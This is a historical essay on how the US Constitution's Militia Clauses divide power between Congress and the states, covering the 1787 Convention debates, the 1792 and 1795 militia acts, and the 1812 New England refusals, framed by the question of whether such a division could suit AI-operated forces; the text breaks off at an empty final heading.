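# Federal rules, state officers: the divided command of the American militia and whether it could be rebuilt for AI-operated forces

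## The powers that the Militia Clauses divide

The Militia Clauses, clauses 15 and 16 of Article I, Section 8 of the United States Constitution, divide power over the militia, meaning the citizens whom the law enrolls for part-time military service under their state. Congress writes the rules on the militia's structure, weapons and drill, and decides when it must serve the nation. The states choose the officers and do the training. The organized militia today is chiefly the National Guard, so governors and presidents still go to court over wording adopted in 1787. The same division might suit military units operated by AI systems, with one body prescribing how to build and test the units and other bodies commanding them. The militia offers more than two centuries of evidence on whether such a division lasts.

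The militia in 1787 was made up of civilians who drilled a few days a year, usually with their own guns. The Heritage Foundation's *The Militia Organization Clause* cites Noah Webster's dictionary, which contrasts them with regular troops, "whose sole occupation is war or military service". Robert Leider and Gregory Maggs explain in the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces' *Calling Forth Clause* that a professional under an enlistment contract could serve in any war, at home or abroad, while a colonial militiaman generally owed only defensive service inside his own colony, often for three months at a time. The British, and the Americans after them, feared a standing army because a separate class of armed professionals could help a government impose tyranny at home. They preferred, at least in theory, to have the whole able-bodied community under arms. But the Revolutionary War had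 persuaded many of the Constitution's framers that the country needed some professionals, so the document provides for both a militia and a professional army.

### What the clauses provide

Clause 15 lets Congress provide for calling forth the militia to carry out federal law, put down insurrections and repel invasions. Clause 16 lets it provide for organizing, arming and disciplining the whole militia, and for governing whatever part of it is serving the United States. Clause 16 also reserves to the states the appointment of officers and the training of the militia according to the discipline Congress has prescribed. Article II, Section 2 makes the President commander in chief of the state militias, but only while they are in actual federal service.

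Most of these verbs had a technical military sense. Rufus King of Massachusetts, speaking for the committee that drafted clause 16, explained some of them to the Convention, according to Madison's account in *Records of the Federal Convention*.

- Organizing means settling the shape of the force: how many men make a company, how many companies make a battalion, and how many officers each unit has. King called it "proportioning the officers & men".
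- Arming means specifying the kind, size and caliber of weapons. King later added that it covered the way men got them, whether from their own pockets, from their state or from the national treasury.
- Disciplining means prescribing the drill, which at the time meant the handling of arms and the movements of troops in formation. Whether it also covers punishment is a question on which King and Madison disagreed at the Convention, and judges were still arguing about it in 2023.
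- Governing means commanding troops and enforcing military law on them, including by punishment. Judge Andrew Oldham (2023), in *Abbott v. Biden*, a federal appeals case about the Texas National Guard, gathers founding-era dictionaries and treatises in support of this sense.
- Calling forth means ordering the militia into federal service for one of the purposes in clause 15.
- Appointing officers means choosing the particular people who will hold commissions.
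- Training means running the drill: assembling the men and putting them through the prescribed exercises.

Disciplining and training the militia are easy to confuse, but the division of power depends on the distinction. Congress disciplines the militia by writing the rules for its training, and the states train it under those rules.

The table shows who holds each power while the militia is under state command and after it enters federal service.

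| Power | At home, under the state | In federal service |
|---|---|---|
| Organizing | Congress sets the structure; the state forms its units to match | Congress |
| Arming | Congress sets the requirements; the state may add rules that do not conflict | Congress |
| Disciplining | Congress prescribes the drill; the state may add rules that do not conflict | Congress |
| Governing | The state, with the governor in command | Congress makes the military law; the President commands |
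| Calling forth | Congress sets the occasions; the President makes the call under its statutes | The call has taken effect; Congress may limit how long it lasts |
| Appointing officers | The state | The state |
| Training | The state, to the drill that Congress prescribed | The text still reserves it to the state; in practice the unit's officers drill their men under the President's command |

Some of these entries rest on inference. Neither clause mentions governors or expressly gives the states the power to govern the militia at home. The states have that power because they had it before 1787 and because clause 16 lets Congress govern only the part in federal service. Oldham reads *Houston v. Moore*, an 1820 Supreme Court case, as letting the states add their own rules on organizing, arming and disciplining. The training entry for federal service is the least certain in the table. The text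 makes no exception for federal service, but a President who commands a unit can hardly leave its training to someone else.

The power to govern the militia clearly passes from the states to the federal government when the militia is called into federal service. Joseph Story, a Supreme Court justice who published a long commentary on the Constitution in 1833, thought that all of this power had to pass. In a passage that Oldham quotes, he argued that military success depends on unity of command, which separate orders from unconnected authorities would destroy. The states keep the power to appoint officers, which clause 16, as printed by the University of Chicago Press, reserves to them with no exception for wartime or federal service. A militia captain on federal duty therefore holds his commission from his state and takes his orders from the President.

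### A Maryland company in the 1790s

An infantry company in Maryland is a good example of how the divided powers fitted together, because the state's legislature passed a detailed militia law in 1793.

The company's drill came from a manual that Friedrich von Steuben had prepared in 1779 as inspector general of the Continental Army, the national army of the Revolution. In May 1792 the U.S. Congress, in *An Act more effectually to provide for the National Defence*, made that manual the standard for the militia of every state. Only Congress could make this decision, and a state had no legal right to refuse it. But a state could easily neglect it, because the act includes no penalty for a state that fails to drill its men and leaves the drilling to officers whom the state appoints. Maryland accepted the standard, at least formally, by reprinting the federal act, including the provision on drill,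 in its own law (Maryland State Archives, *Session Laws, 1793*). In New Hampshire an officer could buy the manual, the federal act and the state's militia law in one volume, *Regulations for the order and discipline of the troops*.

Congress fixed the ranks in each company at one captain, one lieutenant, one ensign, four sergeants, four corporals, a drummer and a fifer or bugler, with 64 privates where convenient, but it left the states to choose the officers. In Maryland the governor and his council appointed them, and the act of 1792 gave the federal government no say in whom they picked. An appointee could decline the post. If he accepted, he swore to be "true and faithful" to the state of Maryland, and the oath in the militia law (Maryland State Archives) does not mention the United States.

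As Congress required, the captain then enrolled every free, able-bodied white male citizen from 18 to 44 who lived within the company's bounds. A man was excused if he had a medical certificate or belonged to an exempt group. Congress exempted its own members, customs officers, mail-coach drivers and men in several other occupations. It also accepted in advance any exemption that a state might add, so every state could lawfully shrink the force that Congress had created. Maryland, for example, exempted ministers of the gospel.

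The state had even more control over musters, the days when the men assembled to drill. Federal law required the commanding officer to train his men by the manual at every muster, but it did not set the number of musters. After 1794, Maryland settled on four a year, two for the company and one each for the battalion and the regiment. The captain chose the day and place of the company's musters. The roll was called an hour after the appointed time, and a private absent without a good excuse owed half a dollar, which the regiment's lieutenant-colonel recovered through a local justice of the peace.

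Congress ordered each militiaman to provide himself with a musket, a bayonet, two spare flints and 24 cartridges, or with a rifle and its equipment. In Maryland, an infantry private who attended without them was fined one cent a day, or nothing if his commanding officer excused him. This is an especially clear case of a rule-setter, the body that prescribes how a force must be organized and trained, depending on someone else to enforce its rules. The President's information came from a duplicate of the return that each state's adjutant general, its chief militia administrator, made to the governor.

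Also in May 1792, the U.S. Congress set the procedure for the last step, calling out the militia, in *An Act to provide for calling forth the Militia*. When people resisted federal law, a Supreme Court justice or a federal district judge first had to notify the President that the resistance was too strong for the courts and marshals, and could stop the process by withholding that notice. The President then decided whether to call the militia. Before using it, he had to issue a proclamation ordering the insurgents to go home. He had to begin with the militia of the state where the trouble was. If those men were too few or refused to act, and Congress was not in session, he could call on the militias of other states.

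That case arose in 1794 with the Whiskey Rebellion, an uprising in western Pennsylvania. On August 7, Secretary of War Henry Knox wrote to the governor of Virginia that the President had directed him to "request" that the governor issue his own order for 3,300 men to stand ready (*Orders for Organizing Militia*). Knox's schedule called for 12,950 men from four states, including 2,000 infantry, 200 cavalry and 150 artillerymen from Maryland. On August 30 the War Department raised Maryland's infantry to 2,500, according to Stagg's *Militia Requirements to Suppress Rebellion*. Knox presumably approached Maryland's governor in the same way, in which case the order reached the company through the state's own chain of command.

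A governor who refused such a request faced no penalty under the act, but any militia officer or soldier who disobeyed the President's orders faced a fine of between one month's and one year's pay. A court-martial could also dismiss an officer, and could jail a private or sergeant who failed to pay, for one month per five dollars. Only militia officers could sit on that court-martial, so the men judging a disobedient captain would also hold state commissions. The President could not keep the company indefinitely, because nobody had to serve more than three months in a year. In 1794 all four states sent men, and in December the House of Representatives passed a resolution thanking them, which appears alongside Knox in *Gratitude for Assisting in the Suppression of the Insurrection*.

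James Madison thought the captain's state commission mattered a good deal. In Federalist No. 46, an essay written to win support for the Constitution, he argued that officers chosen by the states would keep the militia attached to the state governments. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces' *Militia Organization Clause* explains the military side of his argument, which is that if a federal army tried to seize power, the state officers would provide a second chain of command against it.

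Choosing the militia's officers might not let a state restrain the federal government, which writes the rules and makes the call. The Maryland captain owes his post to the governor, and perhaps his loyalty too, but once the call takes effect he is under the President's command and risks his pay and his commission if he disobeys. His state wrote neither his manual nor the conditions of the call. Whether its choice of officers restrains the President depends on what the captain and his men do if the governor objects, and on whether a President who expects them to balk hesitates to call them.

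## How the Convention and the ratifying states reached the division, 1787 to 1788

The delegates at Philadelphia in 1787 had recently seen thirteen separate militias try to fight one war. Military historians cited by the Heritage Foundation say that units from different states were too different to replace one another and that their officers squabbled over rank and command. The national authorities could offer a common drill but could not impose one. In a wartime letter published by DocSouth, the writer, evidently Steuben, sends a governor the Continental Army's new regulations, submits them to his judgment and adds that the Board of War will keep copies ready for the state legislatures. George Washington wanted something firmer. In his *Letter to Alexander Hamilton* of May 1783, he proposed enrolling nearly every citizen from 18 to 50 in the militia, with uniform arms. The next month, in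 his *Circular Letter to the States*, he named a proper peacetime military establishment as one of four things essential to the country's existence.

The Articles of Confederation, the national constitution from 1781, left the militia to the states. Article VI required every state to keep up a "well regulated and disciplined militia" and to store tents and field guns for it, but set no common drill (University of Chicago Press, *Articles of Confederation, arts. 6, 9*). When Congress needed an army, it asked each state for a quota of men in proportion to its white inhabitants. American Heritage's *What do state constitutions say about bearing arms* quotes the passage under which each state's legislature then appointed the regimental officers and raised, clothed and armed the men. Under Article VII, the states appointed officers of the rank of colonel and below, but the article did not cover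 generals (CPTL, *Articles of Confederation*, 2021).

Those provisions on officers covered troops raised for the common defense, which were legally distinct from the militia at home. Still, because of them, the delegates were already familiar with a force in which state-appointed officers served under national command.

Most states neglected their militias after the war. In 1786 indebted farmers in Massachusetts rose up in Shays's Rebellion, and many of the state's militiamen sided with them, according to the Heritage Foundation's essay. The delegates therefore had to deal with militia units that could not easily fight alongside each other and might not obey the government that called them. A common drill would help only with the first problem.

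### 18 August: how much power to hand over

George Mason of Virginia raised the subject on 18 August. According to Teaching American History's *Saturday, August 18*, he hoped the country would keep no peacetime army beyond a few garrisons. It would then depend on its militia, and he did not believe the thirteen states would ever agree on one system for training it.

Before the Convention took up his proposal in detail, it debated the size of the army. Elbridge Gerry of Massachusetts and Luther Martin of Maryland moved to cap the number of troops in peacetime, with Gerry suggesting two or three thousand. General Charles Cotesworth Pinckney of South Carolina asked whether the country should wait for an attack before raising any soldiers. Jonathan Dayton of New Jersey pointed out that nations generally prepare for war while at peace. The Convention rejected the cap without a recorded dissent,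 so when the delegates turned to the militia, they had just left Congress free to keep an army of any size.

Mason now moved to let Congress make laws for the "regulation and discipline" of the state militias, while the states kept the appointment of officers. State appointment was in the proposal from the beginning, even though Mason wanted more federal power over the militia. George Read of Delaware was the only speaker that day who questioned state appointment. He disliked that some states let their legislatures or voters choose officers, and he wanted the Convention to insist at least on appointment by governors.

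The delegates argued much more about how far Congress's own power should reach. They put forward several limits:

- Oliver Ellsworth of Connecticut proposed common arms and drill, with federal rules for militia in federal service. Congress could regulate the militia at home only when a state had neglected to do so. He thought that a state which gave up all authority over its militia would soon count for nothing.
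- John Dickinson of Delaware wanted Congress to control only a quarter of the militia at a time. By rotation, all of it would eventually receive the federal training.
- Mason, afraid that his own motion would turn people against the whole Constitution, cut it to a tenth of the militia in any one year. He later suggested exempting whatever part a state needed for its own use.

General Pinckney revived Mason's original motion because he thought that putting part of the militia under Congress and part under the states would be an "incurable evil". James Madison argued that the power belonged with whoever was responsible for defending the country, and that it did not seem by nature "divisible between two distinct authorities". He said that no single state would feel the whole danger, and none would trust the others to do their share. John Langdon of New Hampshire feared confusion between the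 two authorities more than he feared either of them.

Eight states voted to send Mason's original motion and his reduced one to a committee, Connecticut and New Jersey voted against, and Maryland's delegates split. The committee had one member from each of eleven states, including Mason, General Pinckney, Dickinson, and Roger Sherman, who had seconded Ellsworth's limits.

### 23 August: the clause and the votes

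The committee's text was almost the same as the final clause 16. It had no quota or rotation, so Congress's rules would apply to the whole militia. It also reserved training to the states, which neither of Mason's motions had done.

Sherman moved to strike out the words on training, since the states would have that power anyway unless they gave it up. Ellsworth, also from Connecticut, warned that the same reasoning would make it unnecessary to reserve the appointment of officers to the states. He added that "discipline" was a word of vast extent and might be read to cover every power over the militia. After Rufus King explained the committee's terms, Sherman withdrew his motion.

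King's explanation did not reassure Gerry, who said the clause would turn the states into "drill-sergeants". He said he would as soon see the citizens of Massachusetts disarmed as see their state lose command of the militia. Gerry exaggerated the loss, because the clause left the states in command of the militia at home. But he had noticed that the states' reserved power to train the militia was partly a duty, because they had to carry out the training that Congress prescribed.

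Each state delegation had one vote. Madison recorded these results for 23 August. Dayton's motion and the Ellsworth and Sherman motion were both proposals to replace the committee's wording.

| Proposal | For | Against | States in the minority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dayton: one system of discipline for every militia, but federal organizing, arming and governing only in federal service | 3 | 8 | New Jersey, Maryland, Georgia |
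| Ellsworth and Sherman: uniform arms, drill and organization, with federal government of the militia only in federal service | 1 | 10 | Connecticut |
| The committee's grant of power to Congress | 9 | 2 | Connecticut, Maryland |
| Madison: the states appoint only officers below the rank of general | 3 | 8 | New Hampshire, South Carolina, Georgia |
| The states appoint the officers | No dissent | | |
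| The states train the militia to the federal discipline | 7 | 4 | Delaware, Virginia, South Carolina, Georgia |

The Ellsworth and Sherman substitute lost badly, which is odd because the clause that won divides training in much the same way. Madison described the substitute's object as referring the plan for the militia to the federal government and leaving its execution to the states. It differed from the winning clause mainly because it omitted the broad word "disciplining", which Ellsworth distrusted, and did not spell out the states' control of officers and training.

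Madison's speech against the substitute may explain the vote. He said the states already neglected their militias and would neglect them more as the Union grew stronger and each state relied less on its own defenses. If the matter stayed with them, they would do no better than they had when Congress asked them for money and men. The argument is strong, but it also counts against the clause Madison was defending, which left the actual training to the same states and did not say what Congress could do if they failed to carry it out.

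Dayton objected to uniformity itself. He thought that some states needed more cavalry than others, and that rifles suited some places and muskets others. Martin was confident that the states would never give up the militia, and he expected Congress to pay it even less attention than the states did. Langdon could not understand the jealousy. He said that the state and national governments both belonged to the people, so he was only moving a power from his left hand to his right, which could use it better. Gerry answered that the power was moving from the right hand to the left, and asked whether liberty would be as safe with eighty or a hundred men drawn from the whole continent as with two or three hundred from a single state.

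Madison then proposed that the federal government appoint the militia's generals and the states appoint the officers below them. The Articles had already divided army appointments this way, with the states appointing officers up to colonel. Sherman called the proposal "absolutely inadmissible". He said that if the people were so far asleep as to let the federal government choose the most influential officers, every man of discernment would sound the alarm. Gerry warned that pushing central power too far could end in civil war. Madison replied that the country needed a strong enough common government to prevent disunion and a good militia to prevent large standing armies. His motion lost 3 to 8, though a footnote in Teaching American History's *CC Day 68* reports that the Convention's printed journal counts Georgia against it, which would make the vote 2 to 9.

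The clause reserving the appointment of officers to the states then passed without dissent. Edmund Randolph of Virginia had already explained why a supporter of federal power might be happy with it. The militia was made up of the people, he argued, and he could not see them going into the field to "commit suicide on themselves". Leaving the officers to the states, he said, would protect the public against anything that might cause complaint. For Randolph, at least, state appointment was partly a way to win public acceptance for a power he did not think anybody could abuse.

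The training vote was closer. Four states voted no, including Virginia, whose delegates included Mason, Madison and Randolph. Madison recorded no speeches on the question, but the four may have doubted that state governments would really train anyone, a recurring concern over two days of debate.

Later that day the Convention agreed, again without dissent, to the power to call forth the militia. Gouverneur Morris of Pennsylvania had the words "enforce treaties" struck from the list of purposes because treaties would count as laws anyway. The approved clause did not require any state's consent. Martin claimed in *Genuine Information*, his report to Maryland's legislature, that he had tried to require a state legislature's consent before more than a certain part of its militia could be ordered out of the state. Madison recorded no such motion on 23 August, but Martin may have made it on another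 day or in a form that Madison left out.

### Whether "disciplining" includes punishment

On 23 August Madison said that "disciplining", as King had explained it, did not extend to penalties or to courts-martial for enforcing them. King answered that laws for disciplining must involve penalties and everything necessary to enforce them. General Pinckney preferred the committee's clause and read it as covering fines. The Convention never voted on whether "disciplining" included penalties.

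The two readings differ on who may punish a man for skipping drill. On the narrow reading, Congress may publish a drill manual, but only a state can fine him. King's reading lets Congress set the fine, even while the militia is at home under its governor. Madison wanted an effective militia and thought the states negligent, so his remark may have been a complaint about a gap in the clause, which King then filled. It is unclear from Madison's notes whether he wanted the power to be narrow.

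The question arose again at Virginia's ratifying convention in June 1788. Mason, by then an opponent of the Constitution, told the delegates that the power to discipline the militia included the power to punish, and that Congress might use it to inflict "ignominious punishments" on respectable citizens. He had sat with King on the committee that drafted the clause, and he read it as King did. He feared that Congress would deliberately make militia service hateful so that the militiamen themselves would ask for a standing army to replace it.

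Henry Lee replied that organizing a militia does not include punishing it, which was true but did not address the word "disciplining". Madison and Randolph said that Congress could put militiamen under martial law only during actual federal service. That was a good answer to the fear of permanent martial law, but it did not settle whether Congress could impose ordinary fines. In the record for *Monday, June 16, 1788*, the second day of the debate, Madison argued instead that Virginians would benefit if the federal government changed the penalties, because every state north of Maryland had a milder militia law than Virginia's. This argument that Congress would use the power gently makes most sense if Congress has that power.

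According to the Heritage Foundation's essay, the Virginia and North Carolina conventions both proposed amendments that would have let the states set the penalties for breaches of militia discipline, but neither was adopted. The Fifth Amendment guaranteed militiamen civilian law and civilian trials except in active military service. This gave Mason some of the protection he wanted but did not settle who could fine militiamen for missing a muster.

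### The argument over ratification

Alexander Hamilton of New York wrote the best-known defense of state-appointed officers, *The Federalist 29*, which appeared in a New York newspaper on 9 January 1788. The paper addressed the fear that Congress might form a select corps of eager young militiamen and use it against the public. Hamilton himself wanted a select corps. He argued that drilling the entire population to a professional standard would deprive the country of a huge amount of labor, and that people would not put up with it for long. He thought most of them need only assemble once or twice a year to have their weapons checked, while a smaller body trained seriously.

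Hamilton thought such a corps would not be dangerous because its members would be the sons, brothers and neighbors of everyone else. He added that the states' power to choose the officers "ought at once to extinguish" any remaining worry, since it would always give the states a "preponderating influence over the militia". He was very confident about this but explained very little of it. He acknowledged that the Union would command the militia when necessary, but did not consider what an officer would do if his state and the Union wanted opposite things.

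Randolph argued in Virginia that militia officers would be attached to the states that appointed them, just as federal officers are attached to the federal government because they owe their posts to it (*Saturday, June 14, 1788*). Even a corrupt officer, he said, would stay loyal to the government that appointed him out of self-interest. The states could also choose men known for their attachment to their country. Madison had made a similar argument in Federalist No. 46, where he also compared the size of the militia with that of any possible federal army.

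The opponents mostly worried that Congress would neglect the militia, which state-appointed officers could not prevent. Mason thought that Congress could destroy the militia by doing nothing. If it prescribed no drill and provided no weapons, the militia would decay, and Congress could then present a standing army as the only alternative. He told the convention that a former governor of Pennsylvania had advised Britain forty years earlier to weaken the colonists by letting their militia decline through disuse. William Grayson, another Virginian, cited Scotland and Ireland, whose militias had been left to decline while England had an excellent militia law.

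Martin made the same case in Maryland. He predicted that citizens would not even object to the neglect, because it would free them from a tiresome duty. He also claimed that some delegates in Philadelphia had openly said the states must lose the militia because they would otherwise use it to thwart the federal government. Madison's notes of the two August debates contain nothing so blunt, and Martin was campaigning against the Constitution, so his report calls for some caution.

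Supporters liked to point out that their critics feared both too much use of the militia and too little. Martin replied in *Letters, no. 3* that the two fears were consistent, because a government with full discretion could march the militia off on remote and improper services when that suited it and disarm the militia when it got in the way.

Mason asked for an express statement that the states could arm and discipline their militias if Congress failed to. Madison and George Nicholas said that the states already could, because they and Congress held the power concurrently. Patrick Henry found this absurd. He asked whether Congress then shared the states' power to appoint militia officers, and whether every man would now need two sets of arms and two uniforms. He argued that the sensible reading gave each government exclusive control of the powers assigned to it.

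John Marshall, later chief justice of the United States, gave the best reply. He argued that the states had commanded and governed their militias before the Constitution existed, so their powers did not come from it, and they kept any power they had not given up. Where the Constitution granted Congress a power the states already had, both could use it unless the text excluded the states or the two uses were incompatible. If Congress neglected Virginia's militia, Virginia could import arms and distribute them. This also answered Henry's worry about appointments, since the clause expressly reserves those to the states.

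Henry then asked which call the militia must obey if Virginia faced an insurrection while Congress demanded its men for service in another state. He was sure that it would be the call of Congress. He had a slave revolt particularly in mind, and thought that Virginia would have to wait for federal permission to put one down. Nicholas replied that the Constitution left the states their power to suppress insurrections and gave them federal help as well, and that Congress would hardly call away a state's militia during an insurrection. He was right about state power, but he answered the question of conflicting calls only with a prediction about how Congress would behave, and Henry had been objecting to such predictions for two days.

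### Loyalty, knowledge and cooperation

The speakers in these debates relied on three mechanisms through which the states' share of the militia might restrain the federal government. They often did not distinguish among the three, and the text supports some much more strongly than others.

The first is the loyalty of the officers, on which Hamilton and Randolph relied. The states secured the right to appoint every officer, even when the militia is in federal service. This includes the generals, whose appointment Madison wanted to take from the states. If the federal government dismisses a colonel who sides with his governor, it cannot appoint his successor under this clause and must work with another officer the state chooses.

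But the text guarantees only that the states appoint the officers, not that the officers will be loyal to them. A Virginia delegate named Clay made this point on 14 June. The states might name the officers, he said, but the officers would be sworn to obey the superior power of Congress, so naming them gave no security. Madison spoke next and answered another of Clay's points but not this one. Clay was too certain about the oath, since the one in Maryland's later militia law mentioned only the state. His underlying point still holds, because clause 16 gives an officer in federal service no right to act on any gratitude he feels to his governor, whatever he has sworn.

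Ellsworth and Martin made a separate argument about local knowledge. Ellsworth doubted that a central government could adapt itself to the "local genius of the people". He said, for example, that a fine of three or four shillings would produce more obedience in New England than forty lashes would elsewhere. Martin made the same point about penalties, and thought it absurd to give western settlers facing Indian attack the same arms and drill as militiamen on the coast. Both men were talking about what state governments know, but an officer who lives among his men presumably knows even better who will turn out and what he can ask of them.

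The clause protects this knowledge only indirectly. By reserving training to the states, it gives officers and men a reason to meet before a war begins. It neither requires an officer to come from the same place as his company nor sets a minimum number of musters. Congress may also prescribe the same drill for Maine and Georgia, which is what Martin opposed. An officer who knows his men well is more useful to whoever commands him, and his knowledge restrains that commander only if he is willing to withhold his help.

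The remaining issue is cooperation, because a government that depends on part-time soldiers has to consider whether they will come. Randolph argued that nobody could use the militia against the people because the militia was the people. Hamilton made a similar argument by imagining a tyrant who sent militiamen on a long march to enslave their fellow citizens, only for them to turn around and attack him. Shays's Rebellion had recently shown that militiamen might refuse to act against their neighbors, although the government they failed was their own state's.

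Article I, Section 8, Clause 15 of the Constitution, in the text from the University of Chicago Press, does not mention consent from a state, an officer or the men. As a safeguard, Mason asked the Virginia convention to stop Congress from sending militia beyond an adjoining state unless their own state's legislature agreed. Madison answered that a distance limit would leave states with few neighbors exposed. He added that states which had ignored Congress's requests under the Articles of Confederation would refuse it militia for the same reasons. He saw this power to refuse as the defect that had brought the delegates to Philadelphia.

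Nicholas offered the convention a different safeguard. He said that only Congress would have the power to call forth the militia, and "God forbid" that any one man should hold it. Within four years, Congress gave that decision to the President in the act of May 1792.

The need for cooperation also disappears if the government has other troops. Hamilton admitted this when he asked why a despot with an army would bother with the militia. He proposed to meet the danger by making the militia good enough that the country would not want an army. Congress would decide how large an army to have, because the Convention had rejected Gerry's proposed limit the same afternoon it began to debate the militia.

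## The first militia laws and the governors' refusals, 1792 to 1827

In May 1792, Congress gave the President the power to call forth the militia, with different conditions for different emergencies. If a foreign nation or an Indian tribe invaded, or was about to, he could act on his own judgment. He could call on the states most convenient to the danger and send his orders to any militia officer he thought proper, so he could lawfully bypass a governor. If people rose against a state's own government, he had to wait for its legislature to ask for help, or for its governor to ask if the legislature could not meet. He needed a judge's notice only if people obstructed federal law.

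A governor could therefore ask for the militia, but the act gave him no right to withhold it. Congress did limit how long the President could keep militia from other states in the field against lawbreakers, allowing it only until thirty days after Congress next met. The act was to remain in force for two years and then until the end of the next session of Congress.

Congress also set up a way to enforce the call. If a court-martial fined a militiaman for ignoring it, a federal marshal collected the fine, selling the man's belongings if necessary, and paid it to a federal revenue officer.

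### A standard without penalties or money

Six days later, Congress passed the act on a uniform militia, which had no such provisions but described the force in great detail. Where convenient, five companies made a battalion, two battalions a regiment and four regiments a brigade, or 2,560 privates at 64 to a company. Each division needed an artillery company and a troop of horse, and the horses had to be at least fourteen and a half hands high. After five years, every militia musket was supposed to take a ball weighing an eighteenth of a pound.

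Congress also listed the posts in each unit, from major-general down to fifer, and left the states to fill them. It dealt with the old quarrels over rank between officers from different states by giving precedence to the officer with the older commission. Two officers of the same grade and date drew lots. Congress could thus settle which of two state-appointed officers gave the orders without choosing either of them.

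The 1792 act gave each brigade an inspector, who attended the musters of its regiments and battalions, checked the weapons, supervised the drill and introduced the system in Steuben's manual. But the state appointed the inspector, and he took orders from the state's commander in chief. His findings reached the President only through the state's own return, so the federal government had to rely on each state to report its own failures in drill.

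A bad report had no consequences for the state or for a man who skipped a muster, so Congress never tested Rufus King's view that the power of disciplining the militia included the power to fine militiamen at home. Oldham takes the early history to mean that only the states could put the federal drill into effect and punish men who fell short of it. The act of 1792 fits his reading but does not prove it, because Congress may have had the power and chosen not to use it.

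The act also provided no money for training. Cavalrymen supplied their own horses and uniforms, and company officers had to supply the drum and fife. The main expense Congress accepted was the care of men wounded in federal service. In 1798 Congress passed an act providing arms for the militia, but the Heritage Foundation says the early Congresses never agreed on organization, funding and discipline, and left the country disastrously unprepared.

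Congress was better at updating the rules. In 1820 it passed a new act on militia drill, though the states still had to teach the drill. By 1833, according to Story's *Commentaries on the Constitution*, the militia followed the same general system of drill as the regular army.

### Pennsylvania in 1794 and the act of 1795

The march against the Whiskey Rebellion is the best early example of divided command working. The Heritage Foundation's *Militia Clause* recounts that President Washington followed the procedure in the act. The federal government got its force without needing a large army of its own, and each state kept its place in the chain of command.

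The march succeeded because all four states eventually cooperated. It shows that a willing governor could raise soldiers under federal rules at federal request, but leaves open what would have happened if a governor had refused.

Story later claimed that the government's practice in 1794 had settled that the President alone decides whether an emergency exists. This seems too strong, because Washington could not have called out the militia against the rebels unless a judge, someone outside the executive branch, had notified him that the courts had failed.

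Congress removed that safeguard the following February. It kept most of the wording of the 1792 act on calling forth the militia but made several changes, all of which helped the President.

| | Act of 1792 | Act of 1795 |
|---|---|---|
| Resistance to federal law | A federal judge must notify the President that the courts and marshals cannot cope | The President needs no notice |
| Militia from other states against that resistance | Only if the local militia refuses or is too small, and Congress is not in session | Available at once |
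| Order to the insurgents to disperse | Before the President uses the militia | "Forthwith", with no requirement that it come first |
| Punishment of a disobedient officer | Fine and dismissal | Fine, dismissal and a ban of up to twelve months on holding a militia commission |
| Life of the act | Two years, then to the end of the next session | No expiry date |

In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Houston v. Moore* (1820), Justice William Johnson recalled that Congress had passed the new act with the unrest in Pennsylvania in mind, when it seemed likely that the President would have to give orders directly to parts of the militia. The states lost little legal power in 1795, because the notice that Congress stopped requiring had come from a federal judge. But the ban on holding a commission reduced their control of appointments, since a governor could no longer immediately reappoint a dismissed officer.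 The intrusion was small, because only militia officers could sit on the court-martial that imposed the ban.

Some limits survived, including the three-month cap on service. The President still had to send home militia called out against lawbreakers within thirty days of the start of the next session of Congress. But with the judge's role removed, only the President had a formal role in deciding whether federal law faced resistance that the courts could not handle. The governors of New England soon claimed such a role in a dispute over invasion.

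### Who decides that there is an emergency?

The United States went to war with Britain on June 18, 1812, and the federal government asked Massachusetts and Connecticut for militia to defend the coast. The governors of both states, Federalists who opposed the war, refused.

On August 1, 1812, Governor Caleb Strong of Massachusetts put two questions to his state's highest court (*Governor Caleb Strong to Justices of the Supreme Judicial Court of Massachusetts*). He already had two letters from the secretary of war, the first written six days before the war began, and two from Major General Dearborn. He asked whether a governor could judge for himself if one of the emergencies in clause 15 existed, and whether anyone other than the President and the militia's own officers could command militia in federal service. Justices Theophilus Parsons, Samuel Sewall and Isaac Parker replied without their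 colleagues, who lived too far away to consult in time.

The justices said that the governors had the right to decide whether an emergency existed. They reasoned that the Constitution allows the federal government to use the militia for three purposes but does not give the President or Congress the power to determine that one of them has arisen. The states therefore kept that power, and the governors held it as commanders of the militia. Otherwise, the justices said, the militia would be "at the will of congress" and, under the act of 1795, effectively at the command of the President.

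The governors reasonably feared that if the President alone could decide whether there was an invasion, he could ignore the limits in clause 15 whenever he liked. The Heritage Foundation notes that militia crossed the Canadian border in 1812 and the Florida border in 1818, although clause 15 does not mention foreign campaigns.

Their legal argument was weaker. The states had been free to refuse requests for men before 1787, but clause 15 was written largely to end that freedom. If a governor has to agree that an emergency exists, the federal government can only ask for the militia, as it did under the Articles of Confederation. Madison had warned the Virginia convention about this problem in 1788, and Massachusetts refused his request for militia when he was President in 1812.

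The justices expected no trouble from their rule. They said that such emergencies would be easy to recognize and that concern for the public interest would make the governors comply promptly. But the country had been at war for more than six weeks, and Strong and Madison already disagreed about whether the militia had to turn out.

In November 1812 Madison told Congress that the New England reading was novel and unfortunate. If states could frustrate the federal power to call and command the militia in this way, he said, Americans were not one nation for the purpose that most required it. The New York jurist James Kent reported Madison's answer in his *Commentaries* (1826).

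### Who may give a militia captain his orders?

Strong's question about command was central to the states' power to appoint officers. Suppose Massachusetts appoints a militia captain, a colonel and a brigadier general, and the President then puts all three under a general of the regular army. The state has filled every post that Congress listed for a brigade in 1792, but it neither appointed nor controls the general who decides where the brigade goes.

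The justices thought that putting militia under regular officers would make the states' reserved power to appoint militia officers worthless. They said the President could command the militia in person or through militia officers, but they had seen no constitutional provision that let a regular officer command it for him. They conceded that Congress could make laws to govern militia in federal service, but they would not extend that power to putting regular officers in command.

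The 1787 debates give this view some support. The Convention had rejected Madison's proposal to let the federal government appoint the militia's generals, and that decision would mean much less if the President could place a federal general above the states' generals. But clause 16 reserves to the states the appointment of officers, not the command of troops in federal service, and a regular general who commands a militia brigade does not become one of its officers.

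The justices' rule also had a serious practical problem. They admitted they could not say who would command if militia and regulars formed one army and the President was elsewhere. The senior officer of either force might command everybody, or the two forces might fight side by side as allies, and the justices left that for others to decide. But militia who turned out against a British landing would very likely find regulars there too, and Madison could not be at every fort. Story thought the rule would cause very great embarrassment whenever the two forces served together.

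Connecticut's government agreed that militia in federal service had to stay under state-appointed officers, but it went further and said the United States could not take privates out of a company and leave the officers behind. Kent records its argument that this would weaken the state's militia and eventually destroy it. It would also have made the state's power to appoint officers useless, since those officers would have had no one to command. The governor, his council and the legislature all backed the state's claims to judge whether an emergency existed and to keep regular officers out of command.

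### What the refusals achieved

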